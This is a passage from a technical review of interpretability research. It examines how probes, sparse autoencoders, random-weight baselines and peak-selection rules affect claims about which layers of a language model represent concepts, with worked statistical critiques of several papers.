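Compiled models can also be too easy a test. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used SAEs to pick out the attention components that take part in four compiled tasks, such as sorting a list. The method's AUC was 1.0 on all four. (AUC is the probability that a component that takes part scores higher than one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.) But a component counted as taking part if it wrote anything substantial to the stream, so the method only had to separate components with substantial output from those with almost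 none. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, even trained a network to reconstruct the program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero and that no features overlap. They therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known designs. Of these, 85 come from compiled programs and one is a simplified version of the GPT-2 small circuit for sentences about Mary and John. During training, they made the same interchange interventions in the design and the new model, and penalised any difference between the outputs. Each layer of a compiled program corresponds to the same layer of the new model. They also penalised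 any change in output caused by swapping a component outside the design, since the model could otherwise do part of the computation there.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding the components and connections that perform a task, testing them on the 16 main models and the Mary-and-John model. A method that tests connections by patching them clearly beat one that learns which components to switch off ($p \approx 0.0004$). Plain attribution patching did poorly, although a version with a more careful gradient estimate was competitive. The poor result is a reason for some caution about attribution scores like those Sarkar and Deka used, even though theirs agreed well with exact patching in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each of their models performs a single task and has too few features for superposition.

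### The board in OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT learns from sequences of moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip the discs they trap between their own. The version in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) has 8 layers and 25.3 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It never receives the board as input, but the rules determine the board after every move, so researchers can label all 64 squares exactly.

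In *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), Du, Hong and colleagues trained a similar model and compared probes with SAEs at every layer. The probes classified each square as empty, the player's own or the opponent's, and their accuracy rose with depth. Over ten training runs, Du and colleagues also mapped the squares whose state the best SAE features could predict. These were mainly corners and edges at layer 1. At layers 2 and 4 they also included central squares, where discs flip often.

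Du and colleagues then looked for features that predict whether a disc is stable, meaning neither player can flip it for the rest of the game. Stability is closer to an abstract concept than colour, because it depends on the surrounding discs and on future moves. The table counts the feature-square pairs for which the feature predicted stability with an AUC above 0.8, summed over the 20 features they list for each of two models.

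| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 8 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Second model | 19 | 33 | 32 | 43 | 26 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Both models peak between 25% and 50% of their depth. Du and colleagues conclude that layers 5 to 8 do not appear to learn stability, but those layers have about a third of the pairs in the second model. The second model's counts are approximate because two rows of its list do not match their own totals.

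The probe results for colour pointed to the last layers, but they don't conflict with the table, which concerns stability. Comparing the two methods would require a stability probe at each layer.

The stability features may also detect something simpler than stability. One feature at layer 2 predicts the stability of a corner with an AUC of 0.95, and for the next five squares along the edge the AUC falls steadily from 0.91 to 0.85. A feature that fires whenever the corner is occupied would give this pattern, because the labelling rule counts an edge disc as stable only if an unbroken row of discs connects it to a corner. (As described, the rule also ignores colour, so it counts a white disc beside a black corner as stable, although Black may still be able to flip it.) Detecting an occupied corner only requires registering that one particular move has been played. Du and colleagues accept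 that "stability" may be a combination of corner and edge features.

The board is only a partly known answer, because the rules determine what is on each square but not whether the model represents it, in what form, or at which layer. Early researchers needed nonlinear probes to read the board. Neel Nanda later showed that linear probes are enough if the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". SAEs have been less successful at recovering the board. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi that, according to its title, found only 9 of 180 board-state features with SAEs.

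A linear probe can fail even when its labels are exact. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studies a model trained on short programs, in which it had to track the values assigned to variables. Linear probes at the end of each program line did best at layer 6, where they recovered only 30.87% of the values and 8.90% of complete program states. Patching nevertheless traced the relevant values through the network. The model seems to retrieve each value when it is used instead of keeping a full list in one vector.

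### A story model and an artificial dictionary

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward step has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, which pushes each neuron to specialise. Given descriptions of 100 neurons, a language model could tell which examples activated them with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Each neuron's layer is certain and its meaning is fairly clear, although the meaning still comes from labels.

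For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to retain 95% of the model's probability for "eat". Neurons for particular tokens were in layer 0 (the first), those for hunger and the named character in layers 0 and 1, and those that promoted verbs in layers 2 to 4. The concepts in this case came before the middle of the model. But one prompt can't show how concepts are distributed across the layers, and the model also has a neuron for the moral of a story in layer 2 and one for loud noises in layer 4.

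The same model also provides a test of dictionaries, because an SAE trained on the output of layer 2's feed-forward step should recover the direction that each neuron writes. On average, the closest dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of 0.465 to the true one, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 for random directions. A transcoder, which predicts the step's output from its input, reached 0.709. The test used only layer 2, chosen on the grounds that middle layers have richer semantic features, so it can't show whether SAEs work equally well at every depth.

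*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial features. Each vector has 100 numbers and combines about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which are far more common than others, as in real activations. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the best, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common. A feature census can therefore miss rare abstract features even when the reconstruction looks good.

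### Dictionaries for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They covered every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature.

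The trained and random models had similar scores in many settings, and SAEs reconstructed their activations about equally well. Scores fell to near chance in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, so the labelling method did not cause the similar scores. The random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, such as Pythia-70M, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as size increased.

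Token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different vocabulary items, distinguished the trained models from the random ones. It rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise. This is some of the best evidence that training moves features away from single tokens, although the reported entropy rises across the layers rather than peaking in the middle. High entropy alone isn't sufficient evidence of abstraction, since it was also high in the control with random embeddings.

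Features in a random network can get labels that sound abstract. In a copy of Pythia-6.9B with entirely random weights, a layer-20 feature was described as relating to people or things with authority over something. In all its top examples, the feature fired on "Stark", in names such as Tony Stark and Starkville. A census that sorted features by label could count it as abstract.

Heap and colleagues cite two studies by other researchers that found clearer differences between trained and random models. In one study, label scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In the other, SAEs found much more structure in chess models after training. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its words are already sparse and meaningful before any processing. They allow that SAEs may find something in trained models, but say that average label scores cannot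 show it.

Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to the dictionary instead of the model. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they fixed some of the weights at random values, or kept them close to random ones, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. But one of the three designs left plenty of room for learning, because it let each dictionary direction move until its cosine similarity to the starting direction was 0.8. A direction that has moved this far can have a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ to a real feature at right angles to the start.

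### What random weights keep

A random transformer still receives real text, and its activations retain much of the information in that text. Suppose each block adds a random update that is as long as the starting embedding and orthogonal to everything already in the stream. After $\ell$ blocks, the embedding accounts for $1/(\ell+1)$ of the stream's squared length, which is 50% after one block and 8% after twelve. A probe or an SAE can still find the embedding because it is the same for every occurrence of a token. Multiplying by a random matrix also preserves sparse features. If $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero, then $Wx = (WD)z$ has the same sparse coefficients $z$, but the feature directions change from $D$ to $WD$.

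Information about position also survives random attention, even without a position encoding. Random attention often spreads fairly evenly over the preceding tokens, so it roughly averages their vectors. The average of $t$ unrelated vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of about $\sqrt{t}$, so its length indicates how many tokens came before.

Attention also mixes in the surrounding words. After a block or two, the last position of a text contains traces of most earlier words, which may be enough for a probe to recognise the topic or count the positive words. Random networks can therefore produce several trends with depth:

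- Token identity becomes harder to read.
- Dependence on context, including feature nonlocality, rises and then levels off. The curve for Gemma-2-2B has this shape, so it needs a random baseline too.
- A probe at the last token can improve as attention brings in earlier words, then get worse as random updates accumulate. That would give a peak without any learned concept.

How much survives depends on what the researcher randomises.

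| Control | What it keeps | What a difference from the trained model reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from before training | The architecture and the text | Everything that changed in training, including the size of the weights |
| New random weights with each matrix's trained mean and variance | Also the typical size of the weights at each depth | How training arranged the weights |
| Trained weights, shuffled within each matrix | Also the exact values, including extreme ones | The same, with extreme values ruled out as the cause |
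| Trained embeddings with random blocks | What the embeddings encode about each word | What the blocks add to the embeddings |

Heap and colleagues used all of these except shuffling. Copies with the trained mean and variance resembled the trained model more than the untrained weights did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. A researcher who uses only the untrained weights may therefore mistake an effect of scale for a learned concept. This matters especially for rules that depend on the length of activation vectors, such as Palit and colleagues' steepest rise.

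### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many spots that some passed the threshold by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many findings about neural networks have a similar problem, because the same analysis also "finds" something in a random network. It recommends comparing the score $T$ from the trained model with the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ from $B$ random ones:

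$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \geq T}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is $1/21 \approx 0.048$. The paper applied this test to probes at each layer, using 100 random networks for each of three concepts:

| Concept | Model | Random baseline | Layers that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT-base | All weights random | None, though the gap grows in later layers |
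| Parts of speech | BERT-base | All weights random | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Trained embeddings, random blocks | Clearest in the final layers |

Every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing on sentiment, so a researcher without the random baseline would have reported finding sentiment throughout the network. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the null result, because the test used only 1,000 sentences, and averaging the activations over each sentence preserves information about its words, which is enough to guess the sentiment fairly well.

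The geography result is the most relevant because it concerns a small language model and separates the effect of the embeddings from that of the blocks. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. Most of the location information the probe finds at any layer was therefore already in the embeddings, and the trained blocks' contribution is clearest near the last layer.

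One objection to random baselines is that they test something different from what the probe was meant to test. The paper itself says that BERT's early and late layers do contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the token embeddings. Someone building a detector can use that information whether the model learned it or the text supplied it, but the baseline matters for claims that a layer computes a concept.

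*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many improvements in methods so far, such as limits on the power of probes, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its reply to another objection, that better methods will solve the problem without new statistics. It also exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them.

Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because a trained network can have several correct-looking answers. In the paper's simplest example, two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Suppose one copy is in block 3 and the other in block 8. Deleting either one leaves the output unchanged, and keeping either one is enough to reproduce it, so "the concept is in block 3" and "the concept is in block 8" fit the evidence equally well. An interchange intervention shows that the model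 uses both copies, because setting either one to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output.

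## The same question asked with different settings

When researchers have no known answer to check a result against, they can still repeat the analysis with different texts, another dictionary or another rule for choosing the main peak. If the layer they find for a concept changes a lot, the result depends at least partly on the setting. Finding the same layer again doesn't prove the result is correct, because both analyses may share a mistake.

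### Curves with more than one peak

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts through the layers of 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, order in time, sentiment, negation and moral valence. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its second version, from August 2026, withdraws a good deal of the first. For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts. Henry recorded the residual stream after each block at the last token and computed the separation of the two classes:

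$$S(\ell) = \frac{\|\bar{h}_A^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}_B^{(\ell)}\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A^{(\ell)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B^{(\ell)}\right)}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the average vectors of the two classes. The $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ in the denominator is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the vector, so it measures how spread out the texts within a class are. In the earlier example with toxic texts at (4, 1) and (3, 3) and harmless ones at (1, 1) and (2, 3), the averages are 2 apart. Within each class, the first number has a variance of 0.25 and the second a variance of 1, so $S = 2/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.8$.

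Dividing by the spread stops the curve from rising just because vectors get longer with depth, which was a weakness of the steepest-rise rule. But the denominator includes spread in every direction, even directions that don't affect how well the classes separate. If the second number had a variance of 100, $S$ would fall to about 0.2, although the first number alone would still separate the classes perfectly. Henry acknowledges that the classes may not be equally separable at two layers with the same $S$.

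A separation curve often has several peaks. Henry cuts it at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks and calls each segment a Concept Allocation Zone. The zones cover every layer, so it means very little that a layer is inside one. For causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone spans all 48 layers. Each concept had an average of 2.2 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, order in time has peaks at 17% and 50% of the depth. In OPT-2.7B, causation has three peaks, at 3%, 12% and 72%.

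Anyone who wants a single location for a concept then has to say which peak is the main one. The obvious choice is the tallest. Henry instead uses a composite score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar{S}} \times \left(1 + \frac{C(\ell_{\text{peak}})}{\bar{C}}\right) \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}}$$

Prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of the two low points beside it, and $\bar{S}$ is the average separation over all layers. $C$ is the share of the activations' total variance along their main axis, and $\bar{C}$ is its average over all layers. The width is the number of layers in the zone, and $N$ is the number in the model.

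The two rules can give different results even for a simple curve. Suppose a 12-layer model has an average separation of 0.6, and $C$ equals its average at both peaks, so the middle factor is 2.

| | First peak | Second peak |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 5 | 10 |
| Height | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Prominence | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Width of the zone | 9 layers | 3 layers |
| Composite score | 0.87 | 0.42 |

The concept is at layer 10 when located by height. The composite score puts it at layer 5, mostly because the first zone is three times as wide.

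### From layer 29 to layer 45

In version 1 of the paper, credibility in GPT-2 XL peaked at layer 29 of 48, or 60% of the depth. In version 2, it peaked at layer 45, or 94%. Henry attributes the change to a rebuilt collection of texts, which now actually has 250 pairs per concept. Under the common account, the peak moved from the middle layers to the ones that prepare the output.

Negation moved less. It has two peaks in GPT-2 XL, and the first stayed at layer 13 while the second moved from layer 17 to 19. Their composite scores are close, at 0.44 and 0.41, so a small change in the data could make either the main peak. In a separate check on four models, Henry replaced the texts from one language model with a pool of about 1,400 pairs from 14 models. The order of the broad categories of concept stayed the same, but the peak depth of a concept shifted by a median of about 9.4 percentage points,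 or between four and five layers in GPT-2 XL.

The choice of texts also determines which concept is measured. In a check with 31 human raters, 14 of the 17 concepts in Henry's larger collection held up reasonably well. Moral valence did worst because its pairs contrast good with bad. Both texts in each pair are about morality, so the curve shows where the model separates good from bad, not where it detects that a text is about morality.

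With the new texts, the main peaks in GPT-2 XL are at layer 13 for negation, 21 for order in time, 23 for certainty and moral valence, 24 for sentiment, 25 for causation and 45 for credibility. Five of the seven are in the middle third of the layers, which gives some support to the common account if "located" means "decodable". But these results cover only one model and seven concepts, and negation peaks before the middle third and credibility after it.

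### Whether models agree on the order

Exact layers might vary while the order of the concepts stays the same from model to model. Kendall's rank correlation, the τ that Niu and colleagues applied to BERT, measures this by comparing two orderings pair by pair. If $C$ pairs of concepts come in the same order in both models and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then for $n$ concepts

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

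Take four concepts with these peak depths:

| | Negation | Sentiment | Causation | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Model B, tallest peaks | 30% | 60% | 45% | 70% |
| Model B, highest composite scores | 30% | 60% | 45% | 10% |

Four concepts make six pairs. When each concept is located by its tallest peak, the two models order only sentiment and causation differently, so $\tau = (5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. If credibility has a second peak in model B, at 10%, and the composite score selects that peak, all three pairs that include credibility change from agreement to disagreement. This one concept is then enough to lower $\tau$ to $(2 - 4)/6 \approx -0.33$.

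Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. Henry compared each model's order of the seven concepts (21 pairs) with the average order over all models. In version 1, the median τ was 0.47, which means that 15 or 16 of the 21 pairs agreed, and τ was positive in all 26 models without instruction tuning. In version 2, the median was 0.05, or 11 pairs, and τ was positive in 17 models and negative in 12, which is compatible with chance ($p = 0.54$). But if the main peak is defined as the tallest one, the median for the version 2 data is 0.43, or 15 pairs.

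Henry rightly treats 0.05 as the main result, because the composite score is the paper's official definition, and reports the more favourable figure next to it. But 0.05 isn't obviously closer to the truth. Someone who wants to know where a concept is easiest to read would look for the tallest peak, and the composite score can rank a lower one first because its zone is wide. The difference from version 1 also can't be fully traced, because the published description isn't detailed enough to reproduce the 0.47.

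A companion analysis by Henry of 17 concepts in 28 models found a median τ of 0.40, with positive values in all but one model. It also used the tallest peak, so it does not show whether the order would hold under the other rule. Average depths ranged from 21% for specificity to 81% for exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system), so even if the order is real, these concepts do not share a zone in the middle.

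### Predictions and controls

Henry published seven predictions on a personal website in April 2026, before running the full analysis. In version 1, one was rated as supported and another as partly supported, but none is confirmed in version 2. Three failed. The first was that concepts would follow a common order. The second was that deleting a concept's direction in the middle of its zone would suppress the concept most for the least damage. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, suppression was about the same at every layer after the zone, and damage was lowest near the end. The third was that shallow peaks reflect particular words and deep peaks reflect composition. If so, the directions at shallow peaks should lie closer to the embeddings of words such as "reliable" and "dubious", but the average cosine similarity was about 0.02 at both depths.

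The other four remain open. One is that more abstract concepts should have wider zones. In the 17-concept data, the correlation between abstractness and zone width was 0.31, in the predicted direction. However, Henry assigned the abstractness ranks personally instead of using concreteness ratings as planned. A concept's zones also cover all the layers, so a concept with fewer peaks has wider zones on average, and the correlation may partly reflect the number of peaks.

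Two controls weaken the idea that the peaks and zones mark special layers. The first concerns which layer to take a probe's direction from. Henry found that the first layer after a zone gave a more precise direction than the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model (69%). It gave a more precise direction than a control matched for depth in 263 of the 493 (53%), which is not significant. Probing deeper helps, but choosing the end of the zone in particular appears to add little.

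The second is a test of behaviour. Henry had already deleted concept directions and measured how far the classes moved together. At the edited layer this measurement is circular, because the deleted direction is the difference between the class averages, so removing it necessarily brings them together. Only the effect that reaches the last layer is informative. There, 98% of the faintest zones passed a threshold of 20 percentage points, compared with 28% of layers far from any peak. But the ratio between such shares varies with the threshold, from about 1.7 at 5 points to about 20 at 50 points. The behavioural pilot avoided the circularity by measuring next-token predictions. Deleting the directions changed the predictions, and in 27 of 28 models the effect was specific to the direction. But deleting them at a peak had no more effect than deleting them at matched control layers, so there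 is not yet any behavioural evidence that a peak in the separation curve is where the model relies on the concept.

### Single-token features in different dictionaries

Cho and colleagues studied features at the other end of the scale, those that respond to a single vocabulary item. They analysed 3.9 million features from six models and found that the location of these single-token features varied with the model and, in one case, with the family of SAEs. In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 364 single-token features (91%) were in layer 0. On its own, that result would strongly support the early part of the common account, but in Gemma-2-2B the features were spread over the whole network. In Gemma-3-1B, the pattern depended on whether the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google's family, or were BatchTopK SAEs, in which entries compete for a fixed number of active places.

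| Model and SAE family | First third of layers | Middle third | Last third | Layer with the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, public dictionary | 98% | 2% | <1% | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 45% | 33% | 22% | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 47% | 36% | 17% | 6 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 30% | 39% | 31% | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 27% | 26% | 48% | 0 |

The paper describes the BatchTopK features in Gemma-2-2B as concentrated in later layers, but its own counts are highest at layers 5 to 9 of 25. When the layers are grouped into thirds, the two dictionary families hardly differ in that model. They differ a good deal in Gemma-3-1B, where the last third has 48% of the features under BatchTopK and 31% under the other family. Yet the single layer with the most BatchTopK features in Gemma-3-1B is layer 0, so the top layer alone can be a poor guide to how features are distributed.

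The contrast between GPT-2 and the Gemma models is much harder to interpret, for three reasons.

The most serious is that the counts come from different detectors. For GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues took the 20 tokens that most activate each feature. The strongest activation $v_1$ had to stand clear of the next one $v_2$, with

$$\frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} \geq 0.3$$

so activations of 10 and 6 would pass. One word and its variants also had to fill at least 12 of the 20 places, and it had to be a complete word. The last condition alone reduces the count from 4,227 to 364. The famous 91% therefore describes fewer than a tenth of the features that passed the other two tests.

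For the Gemma models, the detector compares the direction a feature writes with the embedding of every token, without using activations. It again checks for a clear gap between the best match and the next. The gap must reach the 99th percentile for that layer, so at most about 1% of a layer's features can qualify, or 164 of 16,384. Gemma-2-2B's first few layers after layer 0 come close to this limit, with up to 157. The limit favours an even spread across layers. In GPT-2 small, the same detector could have found at most about 246 features in any layer, including layer 0.

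The quota also affects the paper's comparison of SAE types. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, six SAEs of different types but equal size all had between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token features. Cho and colleagues conclude that the type of SAE makes little difference there. The 1% ceiling left those figures little room to differ, although two other types did fall to about 0.4%.

The second detector's results in late layers are also somewhat ambiguous. Gemma models use the same table to turn tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens, so a late feature whose direction matches "Paris" may promote "Paris" as the next word instead of responding to it.

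The second reason is that the paper's prevalence figure for GPT-2 small uses the wrong denominator. The paper reports 1.48%, which is 364 divided by 24,576, but 364 is the count across all 12 layers, while 24,576 is the size of one layer's dictionary. As a share of all 294,912 features, it is 0.12%. For Gemma-2-2B, the counts by layer add up to 2,626 of 425,984 features, or 0.62%. The paper reports that single-token features become rarer as models grow, but when both shares are calculated across all layers, the larger model has the larger share. Neither trend is reliable, because the detectors differ.

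### What "layer 0" means in GPT-2 small

The third reason is the hook point. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the public page for the layer-0 dictionary of GPT-2 small, lists the hook point as the residual stream before the first block. No attention step has run at that point, so a feature there cannot depend on any other word.

The concentration of token-level features in this "layer" follows almost directly from the architecture. Cho and colleagues similarly attribute it to the absence of attention. Their result doesn't show that the first block of GPT-2 small specialises in single tokens, although most readers would take "layer 0" to mean that block.

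According to Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries use activations recorded after each block. Gemma-2-2B's layer 0 therefore corresponds to GPT-2 small's layer 1, since both are the output of the first block. Without layer 0, 17 of GPT-2 small's remaining 33 single-token features are in layer 1. These features are still more common in the early layers, but 33 out of 270,336 is very few to base a depth profile on.

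Cho and colleagues compared the main subspaces of neighbouring dictionaries on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). In GPT-2 small, the value was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 for later pairs. The same hook-point convention explains the low first value, because that comparison is between raw embeddings and the output of the first block.

### The same token under two families

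Cho and colleagues also deleted single-token features one at a time and recorded the change in the model's raw score (logit) for the token in question. As controls they deleted other features with similar activation strengths. The effect was significantly larger than in the controls in 178 of 208 layers, counting each combination of model and SAE family separately. These are the results for the small models:

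| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Average change, first quarter | Average change, last quarter | Rank recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.020 | −0.262 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.182 | 68% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.010 | −0.043 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.070 | −0.229 | 68% |

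The last column gives the share of features whose deletion left the token's rank within about twice its earlier value. The rank was measured with the logit lens at the same layer as the deletion. In the two 8-billion-parameter models with dictionaries from a third family, LlamaScope, the share was 96 to 98%.

In both small models and with both dictionary families, late deletions lower the token's score more than early ones. Part of this trend is expected because an early change leaves more blocks that can compensate. But the trend reverses in Llama-3.1-8B with LlamaScope dictionaries, where the score changed by an average of about −0.76 over the first quarter of the layers and −0.32 over the last. Both the model and the dictionary family differ there, so either could be responsible. The number of significant layers also depends on the dictionary family, doubling from 9 to 18 in Gemma-3-1B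 when the other family is used.

The layer with the lowest $p$-value is a poor guide to where these features matter most, because a $p$-value also falls as the number of features grows. In Gemma-2-2B, the lowest $p$-value is at layer 25 with Gemma Scope and at layer 9 with BatchTopK. The BatchTopK dictionary has 318 single-token features at layer 9, compared with 166 at its last layer, layer 24.

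Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of the effect here. A change of −0.262 multiplies the token's odds by about 0.77 if the other scores stay the same. But the median change over all layers of Gemma-2-2B was only −0.0024 under Gemma Scope and −0.0050 under BatchTopK, so a typical deletion lowers the odds by half a percent or less. The paper calls these features causally necessary, which seems too strong for most of them.

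The effect of the dictionary family is clearest when features are matched by token. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, both dictionaries have a feature for "al", as in "et al." Deleting it lowers the token's score by 0.38 under Gemma Scope (reducing its odds by about a third) and by 2.72 under BatchTopK (reducing them by 93%). Over 627 matched pairs in the two small models, deletions also moved the token further down the ranking under BatchTopK, by an average of 278 places compared with 196 under Gemma Scope.

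Competition between entries is not the whole explanation, because at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionary size held constant, SAEs without a fixed budget had larger effects. The size of the budget also matters. When Cho and colleagues raised the number of active entries in a top-k SAE from 25 to 100, the average effect shrank from −0.152 to −0.036. A depth profile that mixes dictionaries of different sparsity could therefore show a fourfold change from sparsity alone.

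### Dictionaries that differ only in the random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same model and data with the same settings, but from different random starting weights, find only some of the same features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a comparison by Paulo and Belrose (2025) in which only about 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan trained their own top-k SAEs, mostly on the middle block of ten models, and counted a feature as recurring if its cosine similarity to some direction in the other dictionary was at least 0.7. In the five models with the clearest problem, including GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, 47 to 63% of features recurred.

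A new training run may replace one token-level feature with another without changing the proportions in a feature census. But a census normally uses a separately trained dictionary for each layer, so every difference between neighbouring layers includes some variation from the seeds. Lawson and colleagues avoided this by training a single dictionary on all layers, so that a change of seed affects them all together. Someone would still have to train it several times with different seeds to learn how much the profile varies.

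Delisle and Tan found that a model's most important features were less stable across runs than features chosen at random, although one would expect the opposite. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they deleted each one from the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

### Massive activations

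They attribute this to massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at certain token positions. In the middle layers, these values are so large that one axis accounts for most of the variance in the activations (97% in GPT-2, 96% in Pythia-1.4B and 78% in Gemma-2-2B).

An SAE can represent this one axis in many ways. Suppose the vector to reconstruct is (10, 0, 0). One training run might learn the directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), and another might learn (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Each pair reproduces the vector exactly when both directions have a strength of 10, because the parts outside the first dimension cancel. But each direction from one run has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to each direction from the other, so the features do not match.

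Deleting one entry from the first pair leaves (5, −8.7, 0). The −8.7 is an error absent from the original vector, and it can badly disrupt the model. The deleted feature then looks important, although most of the damage comes from the broken cancellation. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of a feature's contribution that lies outside the main axis. In four models, that alone caused 88 to 100% of the damage.

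The two entries in the example have a combined strength of 20, whereas a single entry along the axis would need only 10. A penalty on total strength should therefore favour the single entry and make the result more stable. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty like this in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the main axis before training and restoring it afterwards raised the share to between 73 and 99.5% in the affected models. Neither result means that dictionaries in general become reproducible, as only 44 to 68% of all features recurred with the axis removed.

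The features that jointly rebuild the axis make up about 1% of live features, so they barely affect a census of all live features. But a census limited to features with a large effect on the output would pick up many of these artefacts in the middle layers and fewer where the axis is weaker. In Pythia-1.4B, the axis accounts for much less of the variance at the final layer, and the problem disappears there. Massive activations could therefore account for part of any difference in "important features" between the middle layers and the final layer.

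Reconstruction scores are also hard to compare across depth. If the main axis holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{share unexplained outside the axis}}{\text{share unexplained overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan's middle-layer dictionary for GPT-2 explains 99.6% of the variance but misses about 14% of the variance outside the axis. If the axis held only 30% of the variance in the final layer, and a dictionary there also missed 14% of the rest, it would explain about 90% of the total. The middle layer would seem far better described, even though the two dictionaries did equally well outside the axis.

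The separation curve could have a related problem, since its denominator includes variance along the same axis. Henry notes that a few extreme dimensions can dominate it. It is unclear how much this distorts the curves, because Henry records at the last token, while massive activations often occur at the first. Excluding the first position reduces the axis's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

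### How much each choice changed

The table lists how results changed with the choice of data, rule or dictionary, within the same model or set of models. The changes are measured on different scales, and several are in counts or in effects at a single layer rather than in depth. The choice of texts caused the largest shift in depth. The rows on seeds and the strength penalty cover which features recur, and do not show that any concept moves to another layer.

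| Choice | What it changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt collection of texts | Peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL | Layer 29 to layer 45 of 48 |
| Texts from one language model or from 14 | Peak depth of a concept, four models | Median of 9.4 percentage points |
| Main peak by height or by composite score | Agreement on the order of seven concepts | τ of 0.43 or 0.05 |
| Control matched for depth | How often the layer after a zone beats its comparison layer | 69% to 53% |
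| Complete words only | Single-token features in GPT-2 small | 4,227 to 364 |
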